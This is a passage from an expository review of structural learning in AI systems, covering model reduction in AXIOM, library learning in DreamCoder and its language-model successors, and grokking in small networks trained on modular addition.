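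Suppose an agent has three categories, each with a starting count of 1, and sees 20 animals, ten in the first category and ten in the second. The simpler model lowers the third category's starting count to 0.01. The ratio is about 10.7, so the agent should drop the third category. If one of the 20 animals had belonged to the third category (a split of 10, 9 and 1), the ratio would be about 0.11, which is 9 to 1 in favour of keeping it.

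The calculation uses only the counts, so the agent doesn't have to revisit its data or collect more. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* describes this as reorganising what an agent already knows, and compares it to the moment of insight when somebody solves a problem without learning new facts.

Model reduction worked only moderately well on the animals. In each of 100 runs, the agent had eight slots but met only some of the eight animals, and the researchers checked whether model reduction kept the right number of categories.

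| Animals the agent met | Runs in which it kept the right number |
|---|---|
| 7 | 56 |
| 6 | 69 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 4 | 45 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |

When the researchers gave the agent the correct features of every animal in advance, model reduction found the right number of categories every time. So the errors came from the categories the agent had learned, not from the formula. With only two animals, the agent had typically spread "bird" over two or three slots and "fish" over two or three more. It was using all of these slots, so none looked unnecessary. Smith and colleagues suggested that a program could merge such duplicates, but left this for later work.

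### Merging every 500 frames

AXIOM merges duplicates only among its interaction components. Every 500 frames, it takes up to 2,000 of the interaction components in use and looks for pairs in which each component fits the other's data well. It combines a pair by adding their counts and subtracting the prior once, so the prior isn't counted twice. It then tests the merged model on situations the model itself generates. AXIOM keeps the merge if the model predicts the next reward and motion at least as well as before, and otherwise restores the two originals.

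Merging also lets AXIOM generalise from single events. In Impact, a version of the arcade game Breakout, the player loses a point whenever the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom of the screen. The first few misses happen in different places, so each may start its own component. Suppose two of these components each begin with a count of 1 for losing a point, 1 for no change and 1 for winning a point, and each then records one miss. Each now has the counts (2, 1, 1) and gives a loss a probability of 2/4. Merging them gives (3, 1, 1), which raises the probability to 3/5. The merged component also covers the stretch of screen between the two misses, where the ball has never fallen.

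AXIOM generates the test situations from its own model, so the check can show whether a merger would change the model's current predictions, but not whether those predictions are right.

### Ten games in 10,000 steps

The researchers built Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games, to measure how much an agent can learn from 10,000 steps of play. They wrote the games with help from a language model and based several on arcade classics. Every object is a plain shape in a single colour, and players gain or lose one point at a time. They compared AXIOM with two neural-network systems that they regarded as the best at learning from little experience. BBF learns which actions lead to higher scores without modelling the game, and DreamerV3 learns to predict the game. Each program played each game ten times, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the average total scores, and its last column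 shows AXIOM with merging turned off.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
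| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 |

AXIOM has the highest average score of the three programs in each of six games. It ties with BBF on Aviate and with DreamerV3 on Jump, and it comes last on Cross and Drive. The researchers write that AXIOM was better or level in every game, but their results for Cross and Drive contradict this. On Drive it trails BBF by 12 points, at least twice the standard deviation of either program's scores, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. AXIOM's win on Impact is doubtful, because it leads DreamerV3 by only 21 points and the standard deviations are 45 for AXIOM and 83 for DreamerV3.

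AXIOM's large wins are convincing. In Gold the player walks around a field collecting coins and avoiding dogs, and in Hunt the player picks up useful items and dodges harmful ones. After 10,000 steps, neither of the other programs, BBF and DreamerV3, had learned much in either game. The researchers then gave them 100,000 steps to make sure the games weren't simply too hard for them. On Hunt, BBF reached about the score that AXIOM had reached in 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 still made no progress. On Gold, both improved but levelled off below AXIOM.

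AXIOM also used a smaller model, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model took 18 milliseconds a step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3, but planning took AXIOM another quarter to half a second.

### What merging contributes

Without merging, AXIOM's score falls from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. The player can move freely in two dimensions in these games, so an agent that has to learn about every spot on the screen separately learns slowly. Even the reduced scores are well above those of BBF and DreamerV3, so merging explains much of AXIOM's success on the two games, but not all of it.

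Turning merging off improves the score on Cross from −68 to −34. The player has to cross eight lanes of traffic, and loses a point and returns to the start after each collision. *AXIOM* attributes the lower score with merging to the bonus for learning about interactions. AXIOM soon merges all its experiences of moving up safely into one component. That component then has so much data that the bonus for moving up is small, while the bonus for running into a car of a new colour is still large. So AXIOM keeps running into cars. Without merging, every spot on the road has its own component, and the bonus draws the player towards the far side.

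Removing the bonus raises the score on Cross further, to −7, but only because the agent stops trying to cross after a few collisions. The researchers conclude that merging too early can hurt learning, and leave open how a program should decide when to merge.

The researchers didn't test a version of AXIOM with growth turned off, such as one that starts with a fixed set of components, so we can't tell from the results how much of the advantage comes from adding parts and how much from the built-in assumptions about objects and motion. One variant suggests that the assumptions matter a good deal. The standard version learns how close two objects must be to affect each other. When the researchers set this distance by hand, the score rose in nine of the ten games. It reached −18 on Cross and −22 on Drive, better than both rival programs, but the researchers had to tune the distance to the game.

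### When the colours change

In a separate test, the researchers changed the look of the games halfway through, at step 5,000. In some runs they replaced squares with circles and triangles. AXIOM handled the change well and assigned the new shapes to its existing types. It describes an object's shape only by width and height, so its description of a circle was probably close to that of a square of the same size.

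In other runs, the researchers changed the colour of every object and the background. AXIOM's performance often dropped and then recovered. In Explode, where the player moves a bucket to catch falling bombs, AXIOM created new types for the recoloured bucket and bomb, but misclassified the recoloured bomber as the old bucket. The main text of *AXIOM* attributes the recovery to learning the new types' behaviour from scratch, and the appendix to linking the new types to behaviour AXIOM had already learned.

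When the objects changed colour, AXIOM added new categories, although adjusting the old ones would have been enough. A person would recognise the objects and revise only the colour in each category. AXIOM's rule for adding categories measures only how badly the existing ones fit, and a known object in a new colour can fit as badly as an unknown object. AXIOM merges only interactions, so it has no way to merge the new bomb category with the old one.

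The researchers could fix the problem by hand because they knew which numbers in the model stood for colour. They set AXIOM to ignore colour when assigning types after the change. The drop disappeared in games such as Explode, where shape is enough to tell objects apart. The fix did not help in Hunt or Fruits, where some helpful and harmful objects have the same shape.

DreamerV3's performance also dropped after some colour changes and then recovered. BBF seemed unaffected, but the researchers suspect that at step 5,000 it had not yet learned enough for the change to matter.

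### What the designers still decide

AXIOM can add objects, types, motions and interactions, but no other kinds of part. Its designers also capped the numbers, at 32 objects, 32 types, 500 motions and 5,000 interactions. Fodor's defenders would say that filling a preset slot is not acquiring a new concept. The fixed kinds of part also have practical consequences. When colour is unreliable, a fruit can be told from a rock of the same shape only by what happens when the player touches it. AXIOM can't form a type on that basis, because its types depend only on colour and size. It also can't add a hidden cause for its objects, as the sailor did when she posited air pressure to explain her barometer.

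AXIOM's developers also designed the games to fit the program's assumption that the world consists of separate objects that move in simple ways and seldom affect one another. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) calls the games "simplified Atari-style games" and notes that AXIOM's assumptions are typical of arcade games. The developers name these hand-built assumptions as the main limit of their work, and think a program would have to discover such assumptions from data before it could handle full Atari games or Minecraft.

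Later work applies growth and reduction to other kinds of model. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025), Friston, Parr and colleagues contrast growing a model from nothing with pruning one that starts too large, as engineers do with many neural networks. Pruning produces a general model that can be adapted to many tasks, while growing produces a specialized one.

Their own program first grows a model of a small arcade game and then reduces it. The model consists of discrete states and the transitions between them. The program keeps the transitions that form closed loops through rewarded states and rules out those that lead to a penalty, leaving a set of routes from one reward to the next. This ties the model's structure to the agent's goals much more closely than in AXIOM. Lancelot Da Costa, a co-author, has also worked on aligning agents that learn structure. The program doesn't need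 AXIOM's assumptions about objects and motion, but its designers still decided in advance that the model would consist of states and transitions.

Other groups have each used only one half of the method. The agent in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) keeps several maps of environments it has met, and adds another when none of them explains its observations well enough. The researchers set that threshold in advance, as in AXIOM's published settings. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) uses the reduction step outside simulation. Its model learns by interacting with a physical device, and Bayesian model reduction then removes unnecessary hidden states.

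## DreamCoder, a program writer that names its own building blocks

A learner that writes computer programs can add more kinds of parts than AXIOM can, since a program can describe anything from a drawing to a law of physics. In this approach, a concept is a named piece of program. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, uses addition as an example. Once someone has defined it, other programs can call it by name instead of repeating its steps.

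*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020; revised 2021) introduced a system that makes such definitions for itself. The user supplies a base language of primitives, such as "the first item of a list", and usually 100 to 200 tasks. Each task consists of a few examples, such as [1 2 3] becoming [2 4 6], and DreamCoder has to write a program that reproduces them. It keeps the definitions it makes in a library.

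### Waking, abstraction and dreaming

DreamCoder works in rounds, each with a waking phase and two sleep phases. In the waking phase, it tries to solve a batch of tasks. A neural network takes a task's examples as input and estimates which parts of the language a solution will need. DreamCoder then generates programs, starting with those the network's estimates make most probable, runs them, and keeps up to five that work for each task.

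In the first sleep phase, abstraction, it looks for fragments that the successful programs share. Two programs can do similar things and have little text in common, so DreamCoder first rewrites each one in many equivalent forms. It then adds a shared fragment to the library if this reduces the total description length:

total length = length of the library + sum of the lengths of the programs written with it.

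*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies DreamCoder's method to descriptions of events, gives the rule in this form. Each length is minus the logarithm of a probability, so the combination of library and programs with the shortest total length is also the most probable. A new definition is worth adding only if it shortens the programs by more than it lengthens the library, which is the same trade-off as in model evidence.

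A hundred tasks are too few to train a large neural network, so DreamCoder invents more in its second sleep phase, called dreaming. It assembles random programs from the library, runs them, and treats the results as new tasks. Half of the network's training comes from these tasks and half from real ones that DreamCoder has solved. As the library grows, the invented tasks become more varied and the network guides the search for programs better. DreamCoder then solves more tasks, which gives it more programs in which to look for shared fragments.

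Each round includes both kinds of learning. Adding a definition is structural learning. Training the network is parametric, and so is adjusting the number that sets how often random programs use each library entry.

### What a name saves

Suppose DreamCoder has written one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. If the base language has no command for working through a list, the first program has to spell out the procedure: if the list is empty, return an empty list; otherwise, double the first number and do the same to the rest. The second program differs only in what it does to each number.

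Ellis and colleagues use these two programs to illustrate the abstraction phase. Each has about 10¹⁴ rewritten forms within the limit they set, and DreamCoder stores them all in a compact graph that takes minutes to compute. In one of these forms, the operation on each number is replaced by a blank, and the rest is the same in both programs. Programmers call this shared fragment "map". The totals below assign each symbol a length of one and leave out brackets and variable declarations.

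| | Length without "map" | Length with "map" |
|---|---|---|
| Double every number | 14 | 4 |
| Subtract one from every number | 13 | 4 |
| Definition of "map" | – | 12 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |

Adding "map" lowers the total only once the second program uses it too. If DreamCoder had solved only the first task, the definition would have raised the total from 14 to 16.

Suppose a third task is to double every number and add one. The program takes 16 symbols in the base language but only six with "map". If ten symbols are possible at each step, there are 10¹⁶ programs of length 16. Adding "map" makes eleven symbols possible, but there are only 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, programs of length six. In one comparison, Ellis and colleagues ran a plain search that tried up to 400 million programs per task in 24 hours. At that rate, checking every 16-symbol program would take about 68,000 years, while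 checking every six-symbol program would take about six minutes.

Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of likely options at each step. Naming a building block reduces depth but adds to breadth. For a 16-symbol program that doesn't use "map", the extra option makes the search about 4.6 times as long, and ten unused names would make it 65,536 times as long. The neural network keeps breadth down. If it narrows the eleven options to three, the search for the six-symbol program covers only 729 candidates.

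Fodor would not have counted "map" as a new concept, but the name brought the third program within reach. (Researchers in this field often call any named part a primitive, as Rule and Piantadosi point out, even if it consists of other parts.)

DreamCoder can write shorter programs by building new functions from ones it has already learned. When it worked on lists of numbers, it learned "filter", which keeps the items that pass a test. It used "filter" to find the largest number in a list, and then used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program makes 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

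### What DreamCoder learned in 2020 and 2021

Text editing gives the clearest comparison of DreamCoder before and after learning. In a typical task, DreamCoder is given "Alan Turing" and "A.T." as an example and must write a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." It trained on 128 such tasks and was then tested on 108 from a 2017 programming competition, with ten minutes for each. It solved 3.7 percent before training and 79.6 percent after. Under the competition's looser limits, it solved 84.3 percent, slightly more than the best entrant's 82.4 percent. The competition supplied a hand-made set of primitives for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one library for all of them.

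The researchers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing the library in some runs and the guiding network in others. The full system's advantage was largest in two construction domains, with 160 pictures to draw and 107 block towers to build, half of each set aside for testing. It solved nearly 100 percent of the test tasks, while neither reduced version ever solved more than 60 percent. The drawing library came to include routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and one that repeats any drawing around a centre.

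In another test, DreamCoder had to find the pattern behind five strings, such as $5.70, $3.40 and $2.80. The full system produced new prices such as $2.40. Without the library, the system produced "$5=50", because its pattern allowed any character in place of the decimal point. Without the network, it allowed any number of digits and produced "$873.30".

DreamCoder tended to solve more tasks when its library had more layers of definitions, with a correlation of 0.79. This is weaker evidence than the removal tests, because DreamCoder also improves in other ways as its library deepens during training.

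The physics experiment used 60 laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for school and medical-entrance exams. DreamCoder was given numbers that obeyed each law, and it started with arithmetic and a few list operations. It first built the parts of vector algebra, such as inner products, and then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force. After eight rounds, it had solved 93.3 percent of the tasks in the best of five runs and 84.3 percent on average. An earlier system by some of the same researchers, without DreamCoder's method of rewriting programs, solved 86.6 percent in its best run and 81.1 percent on average, so the new method added little here. The researchers had also already done much of a physicist's work by choosing which quantities to record and supplying data from known laws.

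Rewriting mattered more when DreamCoder had to build list processing itself. It started with recursion and a dozen commands from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, and worked on 20 beginners' exercises without the neural network. It solved all 20 in about five days on 64 processors. Its library contained "fold", which combines a list into a single result, and "unfold", which builds a list from a starting value. DreamCoder defined the other list operations, including "map", in terms of these two. The earlier system ended up with 14 functions to DreamCoder's 11, but they were less general, and it couldn't solve the harder exercises.

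In another test, DreamCoder chose both a formula and the numbers in it. Its search proposed formulas with blanks for the numbers, gradient descent filled the blanks, and a penalty discouraged unnecessary blanks. It found a formula with three adjustable numbers for points from the curve 1.7x² − 2.1x + 1.8, and one with two for points from 2.3/(x − 2.8).

### Language models take over the search

Some successors kept DreamCoder's approach and improved individual steps. Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2023), in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, took new library entries from the guiding network, which already holds information about the parts that solutions need. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) compares several tools for finding shared fragments. One of them, Stitch, is guaranteed to find optimal fragments, but unlike some other tools, it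 can't use rules such as x + y = y + x to match programs that differ only in form.

A larger change came when language models began to write the programs. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) describes LILO, a 2024 system in which a language model guides the writing of programs and a separate algorithm compresses them into a library. LILO also documents the library entries automatically.

In Librarian, the language model proposes the abstractions as well. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Ellis co-wrote, applied it to ordinary Python programs. Librarian sorts the programs into small, related groups and asks a model for eight ways to rewrite each group around shared functions. It discards any version that passes fewer tests than the original and, of the rest, keeps the one with the shortest description. A second language model measures the length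 by the probability it assigns to the code, so familiar, readable code counts as shorter than cryptic code with the same number of characters.

On ten collections of programming contest solutions, Librarian cut the total description length by 47 percent, and the share of tests passed rose by about six points to 90.7 percent. A library held about ten functions, and programs called each one about five times on average, but 38 percent of the functions were used only once.

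Language models also weaken the argument that named building blocks are valuable because they reduce search. In the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another, and a human programmer had written a special language for the task. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write programs in that language. The model was given five solved examples and produced five answers per puzzle, and the researchers kept the shortest correct program. This yielded a correct program for 361 of 392 puzzles. The puzzles are public, so some may have been in Gemini's training data, but a blind search through every program of the same length could not have succeeded in five attempts. A name probably saves far less search for a model that can already guess most of a program.

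DreamCoder's design still influenced some entries on these puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a language-model system modelled on DreamCoder that scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 a puzzle, and 26.0 percent on the later ARC-AGI-2. General-purpose models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2.

### Whether the systems reuse what they store

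A definition that only one program uses lengthens the total, as "map" would have done with a single task. Many language-model systems store new parts without checking whether more than one program will use them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two such systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, and found that they hardly ever reused a stored function. Further tests suggested that the systems' gains came mainly from correcting errors and comparing several answers to the same question.

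The same researchers studied LEGO-Prover more closely in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). LEGO-Prover turns ordinary proofs into ones that a computer can check, and stores lemmas (small results that may help in later proofs). With the model GPT-4o mini, it produced 189 successful proofs over three runs, drawing on 583 stored lemmas. Thirteen of the proofs contained a lemma copied word for word, but no lemma was copied into more than one proof. The researchers also looked for lemmas that the model had adapted, and found no sign that any of these helped with more than one problem.

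LEGO-Prover's apparent advantage came from extra computation. With GPT-4o and an equal number of attempts, it solved 29.3 percent of a sample of problems, while a simpler method with no library solved 23.1 percent. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. When both methods used the same amount, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 percent and the simpler method 23.1 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With GPT-4o mini and equal computation, the simpler method solved 35.9 percent and LEGO-Prover 17.5 percent.

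Coding agents had a related problem. Kovačič and colleagues asked agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini to combine several small code projects around a common library. In the five cases they report, the description length grew to 1.9 to 9.1 times the original. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. Far stronger agents have replaced these models, so the failures may be out of date. Evaluations of newer agents, including those that store tools they have written, still need to count reuse and compare systems given equal resources.

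Even a learner that tests every definition against past tasks may store the wrong definitions if the tasks change. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), 60 people built patterns on a grid by combining simple shapes. They could save any intermediate shape as a "helper" for later patterns. For half of them, each new pattern extended an earlier one. The other half got groups of four patterns that shared a hidden shape, chosen so that earlier patterns in the group offered no shortcut to later ones.

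With helpers, people needed about four steps per pattern in both versions, while programs written without helpers needed about nine. A search program without a library reached its computing limit on the seventh pattern of the first version and the ninth of the second. When patterns extended one another, a DreamCoder-style rule for choosing helpers did almost as well as possible. With the hidden shapes, people's helpers shortened the programs for the whole series more than the helpers chosen by that rule or by GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting.

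Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers with future tasks in mind. However, the human library in this comparison contains the helpers that people in the group made most often, so it may be better than any one person's library. The researchers also haven't built a program that predicts future tasks and chooses helpers accordingly.

### What still has to come from people

DreamCoder's users choose its base language, which must be able to express a solution to every task. They also have to find tasks that range from easy to hard and share useful parts, because DreamCoder learns from the easy ones what it needs for the harder ones. In the main list-processing tests, it started with "map" and "fold". It started with less in the Lisp experiment, but took about a year of processor time for 20 exercises. Ellis and colleagues therefore recommend building in more knowledge,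 much as children start life with some understanding of objects and space. DreamCoder also can't invent new types of data, only functions that work on the types it already has.

All these systems also depend on an automatic check. DreamCoder compares a program's output with the right answer, Librarian runs tests, and LEGO-Prover uses a proof checker. For tasks where nobody can write such a check, the systems cannot identify which solutions are worth learning from.

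Errors in the data also cause problems. In list processing, a program has to reproduce every example exactly, so one mistyped number gives the correct program a probability of zero. The text-pattern tests were less strict. Given several negative decimals and a single "−1", DreamCoder wrote a program that usually produces decimals and occasionally a whole number. Its developers expected messier data to require more help from neural networks.

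Exact rules may also be a poor description of human concepts. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, studied a game in which people see a few numbers from an unknown program and judge which others it would produce. Given 66 and 78, a Bayesian model with 5,084 possible rules assigns "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53, but people mostly miss that rule or find it unconvincing. Lake and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the Bayesian model, then adjusted its weights to fit people's answers. On new sets of numbers, the network's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's judgements, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model. Refitting the prior probabilities of all its rules to people's answers raised the Bayesian model's correlation only to 0.67.

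## Two small neural networks: modular addition and planetary orbits

AXIOM and DreamCoder add separate, identifiable parts to their models, so we can see when they learn structurally. Training an ordinary neural network changes only its weights. Prazdny (1987) argued in *Inducing (New) Rules Is Different From Adjusting (Old) Parameters* that such networks do not learn new concepts.

Prazdny tested networks on parity, the task of working out whether a row of 1s and 0s contains an odd number of 1s. Someone who has the concept can apply it to a row of any length, for instance by moving along the row and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. Prazdny trained networks on rows of n digits, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for rows of n + 1. None of the networks that started from those weights learned the longer task. He concluded that networks find regularities in one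 situation and miss the concept behind them. He thought a system would need a separate mechanism that monitors the network across many situations to learn concepts, and probably the ability to build symbolic structures.

Prazdny was applying the behavioural test for structural learning. But his short paper gives no network sizes or numbers of runs, and the failure of small networks in 1987 doesn't show that every network must fail. Researchers have since studied in detail what networks learn on two simple tasks.

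### Fixed features and changing features

Whether a network can gain anything like a new concept depends partly on how far training changes its features. In what researchers call the lazy regime, the weights hardly move from their random starting values, and the output is close to

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀).

Here θ is the list of weights and θ₀ their starting values. ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly the output for input x responds to a tiny change in each weight at the start of training. These responses vary with the input but stay the same throughout training, so they act as a fixed set of features. Training only changes how much of each feature is added, so it is parametric learning at every level of description.

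Suppose a tiny network computes a·cos(bx), with both weights, a and b, starting at 1. Its fixed features are cos x and −x·sin x. If training moves b to 1.01, the output at x = 2 changes from −0.416 to −0.434, and the formula based on these features gives the same result. If training moves b to 3, the formula gives −4.05, but the actual output is 0.96. The network now computes a faster wave, which no mixture of the two starting features could produce. Training that changes the features in this way is called the rich regime, or feature learning.

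*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that the regime of a very wide network depends on the relationship between its width, the size of its starting weights and the learning rate. With the standard settings, such a network is lazy, because it has so many weights that each needs to move only slightly to correct the output. However, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) found that the division may be too simple, because as networks get wider, the change in each hidden unit shrinks towards zero but the combined change in the whole layer doesn't.

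### Clock arithmetic and delayed generalisation

Modular addition is addition on a clock with any number of hours, usually a prime number in these experiments. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on such tasks often memorise the training examples and then, much later, suddenly become accurate on examples outside the training set. They called this grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that some researchers suspected grokking was a quirk of transformers, the type of network behind language models, until others found it in simpler networks.

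Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. They trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

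The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which puts it at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the right answer gets the highest score.

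With a single hand, the neighbouring answers score almost as well. A second hand that turns 150° for each hour instead of 30° separates them:

| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score with 30° per hour | Score with 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
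| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The transformer used the equivalent of five clock hands, which go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as the input runs through the 113 numbers.

### How the researchers checked the method

Nanda and colleagues first found waves in the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the weights that represent the input numbers, and the later parts of the network made substantial use of five of these. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the unit's variation.

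A pattern in the weights might play no part in the answers, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the error by 70 percent. When the researchers blocked the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies to the output, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability. This is strong evidence that the network depends almost entirely on the trigonometric method.

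The researchers then measured the network's error at saved stages of training, first using only the five frequencies and then with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples without using the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually developed the trigonometric method, although its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The apparently sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a long, gradual process.

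The network replaced its memorised answers because of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it once both fit the training data. Weight decay works rather like the complexity penalty in the model evidence. Without it or something similar, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, they learned the training pairs and the unseen pairs at the same time.

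This account of grokking as a contest between two solutions predicts that a network that has generalised will go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Vikrant Varma and colleagues found that it does, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks. The progress measures are less useful for prediction, because researchers have to know the five frequencies of the finished network before they can look for them earlier in training.

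### Where the waves come from

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent's use of waves isn't explained by the fact that waves can represent clock arithmetic. It traces the waves to statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains which wave each hidden unit ends up with. It studies a simpler network with 512 hidden units on a 23-hour clock, where 11 frequencies are possible.

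The weights of each unit start as a random list of 23 numbers. Any such list is a sum of waves plus a constant, so every unit starts with a little of each frequency. During training, the frequencies compete within the unit. The winner tends to be a frequency that starts strong and whose waves in the unit's input and output weights are already well aligned. Its growth accelerates until it dominates the unit. The researchers call this a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. They proved the result for a simplified network with small starting weights.

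If a defender of Fodor said that all the waves were there from the start and training only selected among them, the claim would be as empty as the tautology that Smolensky described, because every list of 23 numbers contains all the waves in this sense. Before training, no unit computed a single clean wave, and the units didn't work together. By the end, each unit gave the right answer mixed with noise, and most of the noise cancelled when the network added up the units' outputs. In an idealised version of the network, the cancellation leaves two false peaks, half as high as the true one, at twice each input. For 3 + 8 on the 23-hour clock, the highest score goes to 11, and the false peaks are at 6 and 16.

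When He and colleagues trained the network on three quarters of the pairs, it first learned those pairs and their mirror images (8 + 3 if it had trained on 3 + 8), but failed on all other unseen pairs. Getting the mirror images right doesn't show that it had learned a rule, because this network adds the representations of its two inputs, so their order can't affect the answer.

### A second account of the transition

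Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain why the general solution should be preferred without referring to waves. They ask how precisely the weights have to be set for a solution to work. The share of nearby weight settings whose error is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as

ε^λ,

where λ is a number called the local learning coefficient. For ε = 0.01, the share is about 1 in 100 if λ is 1 and 1 in 10,000 if λ is 2. A solution with a small λ therefore occupies more of the space of possible weights. For n training examples, the log evidence for a solution is approximately

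−n × (training error) − λ × log n.

The log evidence again consists of a term for accuracy and a penalty for complexity, which grows with λ. A memorised solution and a general one may both have a training error near zero, in which case the one with the smaller λ has the higher evidence.

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on a 53-hour clock, using 100 different random starts. On average, λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed and accuracy on the training pairs hardly changed. They estimated λ from the training data alone, so they had a sign of generalisation without using any test examples.

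Their formulas for λ do not predict this fall. For a network of this size, they give at most 27,136 for the memorised solution and 80,896 for a typical late one. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first formula counts only the output weights, and the second number would be lower if many hidden units duplicated one another. The evidence for the account is therefore the measured curves. The theory also ranks solutions without predicting when gradient descent will move from one to the other.

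### Changed features may be no better

Göring, London and colleagues (2025) show in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that a large change in a network's features is not a reliable sign that it generalises well. They trained an image classifier on photographs with the correct labels and again with the labels shuffled at random. A standard measure of how far the features had changed did not distinguish the two cases, even though no network can generalise from shuffled labels.

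In another test, the networks learned functions that build up in steps, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. With enough data, the measure did show more change for true labels than for shuffled ones. The researchers then multiplied the networks' output by 100, which lets smaller weight changes fit the data. The difference between true and shuffled labels disappeared, but the error on new examples stayed about the same.

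They suggest measuring the benefit of a trained network's features by calculating the error its lazy version would have had on the same data, then subtracting the network's own error. On the step-like functions, the network's error became orders of magnitude smaller once it had more than about 1,000 examples. On the photographs, the two did about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples. A network can also generalise well with almost no change if its starting features already suit the task. A change in a network's features during training therefore doesn't, alone, show that it has learned a useful concept.

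### Accurate orbits and no law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned the law behind them. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the 17th century. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that can't be solved with Kepler's ellipses.

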